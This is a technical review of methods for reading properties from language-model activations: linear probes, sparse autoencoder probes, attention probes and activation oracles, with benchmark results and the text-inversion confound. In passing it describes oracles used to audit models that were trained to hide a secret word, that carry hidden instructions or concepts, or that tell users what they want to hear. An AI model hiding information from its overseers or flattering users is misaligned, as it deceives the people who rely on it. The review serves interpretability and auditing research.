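Researchers can also use labelled sentences to test interpretability methods. A method that reveals what a model represents should recover the tense or language of a sentence from an activation at least as well as a plain probe. Valer and colleagues compared the Jacobian method with their trained probe in this way. Other researchers have run larger comparisons for sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features, and for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about activations.

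The test is most informative when a method fails it. If a linear probe finds a sentence's tense and another method doesn't, the information was there and the second method missed it. Passing is weaker evidence that a method works, because counting words might do just as well. The comparison also has to account for how many labels each method gets, since a probe trained on 8,000 labelled sentences has a large advantage over a method that gets none.

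### How a sparse autoencoder becomes a probe

Single entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation h as a much longer list z, with one value for each learned feature, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

h ≈ W_d z + b_d

The function f sets small values to zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction from few non-zero values and needs no labels. One SAE for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 features, and about 114 are active at a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

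To build a probe for a label such as "future", Kantamneni and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the training sentences and keep the activation at the last token of each.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE to get z.
3. For every feature, compare its average value on future sentences with its average on the others, and keep the k features with the largest differences.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values. An L1 penalty, λ Σ|w_i|, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

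A feature that averages 3.0 on future sentences and 0.2 on the rest would very likely be selected. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 and k = 128. A plain probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so an SAE probe with 16 is much less able to fit chance patterns. But the SAE loses part of the activation, and it may have no feature that matches the label.

### The comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with two labels each. Some tasks are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used five baseline methods on the activations:

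- logistic regression with L2 regularisation
- logistic regression on the few directions along which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small multi-layer network

In practice, a researcher has to choose among methods without seeing the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this by picking the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recording its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The researcher would pick the SAE probe, and adding it would lower the final score from 0.90 to 0.88. If the researcher chose by test score, adding a method could never lower the final score,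 so even a useless method would look slightly helpful.

In the label-flip and distribution-shift tests, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Balanced labels, up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, slight drop in average test AUC |
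| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Label flips | 11 shares of wrong training labels, from 0% to 50% | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Altered test examples for 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

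The result for scarce data is the most damaging to the case for SAE probes. With only a handful of examples, a probe restricted to 16 meaningful features should have its best chance against one with thousands of weights. The selection procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in some of the harder conditions, but they did no better on the test data.

SAE probes with 128 features showed no advantage when labels were flipped at random, although a single feature's good results on the disputed grammar labels in CoLA had suggested they might.

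The distribution shifts included translated texts, altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. A feature that detects "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, which explains the drop. An SAE probe could fail in the same way on subjectivity data like that of Valer and colleagues, which mix five languages.

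They also checked whether irrelevant features caused the losses from the shift. OpenAI's o1 ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and dropping the low-ranked ones raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks. These gains are much smaller than the losses, so most of the loss comes from the relevant features.

Eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 showed a slight upward trend on these tasks, but it was well within the noise. Better SAEs might still change the result, though there is little sign of that so far.

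All of these tests used base models. Most used Gemma 2 9B, but Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. Valer and colleagues probed instruction-tuned models, whose activations can differ from those of base models. This difference seems unlikely to favour SAEs, because a plain probe is easy to refit on the new activations, while an SAE trained on the base model may reconstruct them less accurately.

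### Probes that use every token

An earlier study at Anthropic by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It covered one dataset, and its probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. The baseline also used the highest value of each entry of the activation, which works poorly because a single entry has no particular meaning.

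Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes had beaten the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token. When the SAE probes could use all tokens, they won on 19.6%. Then Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines access to all tokens too, through an attention probe:

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), with a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t. The vector q sets each token's weight, and v scores the activations as an ordinary linear probe would. With this baseline added, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

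The research organisation EleutherAI later tested attention probes with up to eight pairs of q and v. On one group of datasets, the eight-pair probes mostly beat probes on the average activation. On another group, they were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe. An attention probe is therefore a useful extra baseline, but it does not replace the simpler ones.

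### Results that favour SAEs

Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets. Those probes used several tokens and all the features, each reduced to "active" or "inactive", while the baselines used one token, so the comparison has the same weakness as Anthropic's. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried reducing features to active or inactive, and it did not help much.

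*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, in image models, classifiers trained on SAE features generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of image than classifiers trained on the original activations, the reverse of the result for text. The paper suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may have made the classes easier to fit. The result is a reason not to dismiss SAEs, but it is weak evidence about how well they work for sentence labels.

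*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers an explanation for why SAEs and linear probes alike can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Imagine three concepts in a plane, with directions a, b and c of equal length at 120° to each other, so that a + b + c = 0. A probe for the first concept trains on texts that contain a and b and on texts that contain b and c. The difference of means is

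(a + b) − (b + c) = a − c

A new text that contains a and c has the activation a + c. Its score, (a − c) · (a + c), is zero, halfway between the two training groups, so the probe cannot detect the first concept in the text.

Sparse coding can identify a and c because it searches, separately for each activation, for the smallest set of concepts that adds up to that activation in positive amounts. An SAE has to find the features in one pass through its encoder. In a toy example with one combination held out, sparse coding recovered all the concepts, while an SAE failed even when its training included the true concepts. If language models behave like the toy example, the problem is how SAEs find the features, and better inference might help where larger SAEs have not.

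### Questioning an activation in words

Probes and SAE probes both need labelled examples of the property in question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models that need only a question. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the model under study, and learns to answer questions about the target's activations. For "I will be going to the concert", it works like this:

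1. The target model processes the sentence, and the researcher keeps the activation at one or more positions in one layer.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this statement in the future tense?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds the target's activation h to the oracle's own activation x at the placeholder.
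4. The oracle answers in words.

The formula for the third step is

x′ = x + |x| (h / |h|)

where |x| is the length of the vector x. The oracle thus gets the direction of h but not its length, which a linear probe can use. Replacing x entirely had caused the activations at the placeholders to grow up to 100,000-fold during training. The oracle's prompt does not include the sentence.

The training set has about a million examples. About 600,000 are requests for the words before or after the activations, and 64,000 are questions about hidden instructions given to the target model. The other 336,000 come from seven yes/no tasks with 48,000 examples each. These tasks cover tense, truth (using statements from Marks and Tegmark), factual relations, sentiment, gender, names, and whether one sentence follows from another. The four target models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku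 3.5, were all instruction-tuned.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on seven tasks that were not in the training data, with 250 examples each and three wordings of every question. The tasks were to identify the language of a text, the topic of a news story, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline is about Trump, Obama or China (one task each), and whether a historical figure was male. The last four came from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection. The oracles generalised to these tasks, whereas the same models without the training answered almost at random.

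#### How accurate the oracles are

Two later projects give figures for individual tasks. *Reading Between the Layers* compared the published oracles for Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B with new versions that get activations from several layers at once. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained an oracle for Qwen2.5 7B with the original procedure. Guessing gives 50% in every column.

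| Oracle | Language | Singular or plural | News topic | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, one layer | about 60% | about 60% | not given | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B, six layers | 80–90% | 80–90% | not given | up to 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, one layer | not given | not given | not given | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B, three layers | not given | not given | not given | 76–78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one layer | 92.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | not given |

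On the seven training tasks, which include tense and truth, the Qwen2.5 oracle scored between 80% and 99%.

The oracle's score of about 60% on language is poor for a question like "Is this text written in English?" Valer and colleagues' probe, reading Llama's middle layer, matched nearly all of the model's answers about language, with 20 languages to choose from. Unless Qwen differs greatly from Llama, the information was still in the middle layer and the oracle did not use it. *Reading Between the Layers* suggests that language may be computed in early layers, which an oracle limited to the middle of the model would miss, and this may explain part of the low score.

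The gap between about 60% and 92.5% is also far too large to be sampling error, which is about six points at most for 250 examples. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. In one example from *Reading Between the Layers*, removing the punctuation at the end of the text changed the oracle's answer about the text's language.

How well an oracle works also depends on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the model, and the oracles also worked at 33% and 66%. They did much worse in the first tenth of the layers, where less information is available and where they had never trained. Linear probes avoid the second problem because researchers can refit them at each layer.

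Karvonen and colleagues did not include a linear probe in their comparison on the held-out tasks. The closest evidence is in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), where oracles trained on narrow tasks about a model's reasoning consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A researcher who already has labelled sentences therefore gains little from an oracle. Oracles are attractive because a researcher can ask a question instead of building a dataset. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the original work, describes this as having probes "on demand".

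### Text inversion

An oracle can get the tense right without finding anything about tense in the activation. It may instead recover the words "I will be going" and classify them, as any language model could, which is called text inversion. The correct answer then shows that the activation preserves the sentence, which the researcher could have read directly. Any method that uses activations has this problem, but oracles are especially prone to it because 60% of their training examples train them to recover nearby words.

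Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how well text inversion can perform. They tested an earlier kind of oracle on six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations and had Llama 3.1 8B answer from the reconstruction alone. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each task.

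| What the answering model gets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Activations of all tokens | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from all activations | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from one activation | about 0.3 |

The first three rows are the same, so these questions cannot show that the oracle extracts anything beyond the text. The last row shows why Karvonen and colleagues used a single activation for two thirds of their classification training and for all the held-out tasks. One activation preserves too little of the text to reconstruct it fully.

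This reduces text inversion but doesn't eliminate it. An oracle needs to recover only one Dutch word to identify the language, and an eight-token sentence is probably easier to reconstruct from its last activation than a long passage.

#### The oracle's own knowledge

The truth task has a further difficulty, because the oracle is itself a language model that has learned facts. If the oracle recovers "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" from the activation, it can use those facts to label the statement false, whether or not the target model had done so.

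Li and colleagues showed that this can happen. They taught an oracle facts about invented people that the target model had never seen, then gave it the target's activations for texts containing those people's names. An oracle that reported only what the target had learned should have failed, but theirs answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact. Anthropic's summary describes a subtler case, where a model may have detected several things about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle may make that inference itself.

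A test is cleaner when the information is in the target model but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave them only a person's name, and asked an oracle that had not been trained on the biographies for details such as that person's favourite food and sport. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 about 35%, compared with about 5% for an untrained open model. Text inversion cannot explain the difference. The scores are low, but linear probes averaged only about 25% on a similar dataset by Li and colleagues, so these facts may be hard to read from the activations with any method.

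Another approach keeps the words the same and changes the text before them. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which a model worked on a problem that was either complete or missing a key fact. The oracle received activations for exactly the same words in both cases and was asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs, even though the activations should differ because they depend on the earlier text.

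### Advice on evaluating oracles

Bauer and colleagues (June 2026) built a set of tests for oracles and recommend using AUC instead of accuracy for yes/no questions. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, so their accuracy can be at chance even when they give "Yes" a higher probability on the examples where it is correct. In a test of detecting whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. This bias may also partly explain the 60% on language.

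This does not resolve every poor result. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* already reported AUC for a similar task, and the oracle's best score was 0.60. A linear probe scored 0.77, but it was tested on its training data, which probably inflated its score.

Bauer and colleagues also advise giving the oracle at least 20 tokens when comparing it with a model given only the text. When asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. The advice makes sense for questions about long chains of reasoning but suits short sentences poorly, since many have fewer than 20 tokens and giving the oracle all of them makes text inversion easy. For tense or language, it is better to use a single activation and a text-only baseline, which shows how much of the score the words alone can explain.

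For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling the oracle's answer several times and keeping it only when most samples agree. When an oracle had to name a secret word that a model was trained to hide, its answers were right 46.6% of the time. In the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule out text inversion, so Bauer and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model without activations can solve the task, and reading the oracle's answers by hand.

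When the list of labels is fixed, a simpler option is to score each label by the probability the oracle gives it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this on four oracles, which had to identify one of 20 secret words. Scoring the candidates was more accurate than letting the oracle write freely, in some cases more than twice as accurate. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. For tense, a researcher could compare the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future", as Valer and colleagues did with the model's own answers.

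### Whether simple tasks are a fair test

Simple tasks are useful because people know the answers. If an oracle cannot tell whether a text is in English, there is little reason to trust what it says about a hidden motive that nobody can check. Training a probe on the same activations helps show whether the oracle failed or the information was missing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles that miss concepts hidden in fine-tuned models. Linear probes told the models apart with more than 98% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The oracles' failure therefore cannot be explained by a lack of differences in the activations, although the probes may have recognised each model by some trace of fine-tuning other than the hidden concept.

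However, simple tasks test SAEs and oracles on the job that probes do best. SAEs are meant to find features that nobody thought to label, which a test with known labels cannot measure. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that probing is only a proxy, and that even a perfect set of features might improve probes only slightly. Oracles look better on tasks for which nobody could train a probe in advance. On one set of hidden words, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

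The tasks can also be so easy that they don't separate good methods from bad ones. Researchers still use them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) compares SAEs on sentiment, news topics and emotions. It includes two useful checks, one probe on the full activation and another on 20 randomly chosen active features. If random features do nearly as well as selected ones, the task cannot show that the selected features mean anything.

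On balance, failing a simple task should count heavily against a method that claims to read the property being tested, but passing should count for little unless a baseline that sees only the text scores lower. The task is much more demanding when the target model and the oracle would answer differently, as Li and colleagues suggest. For example, a researcher could fine-tune the target to treat "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" as true and leave the oracle unchanged. An oracle that reads the target's judgement should then answer "true", while one that reconstructs the sentence and judges it itself should answer "false".
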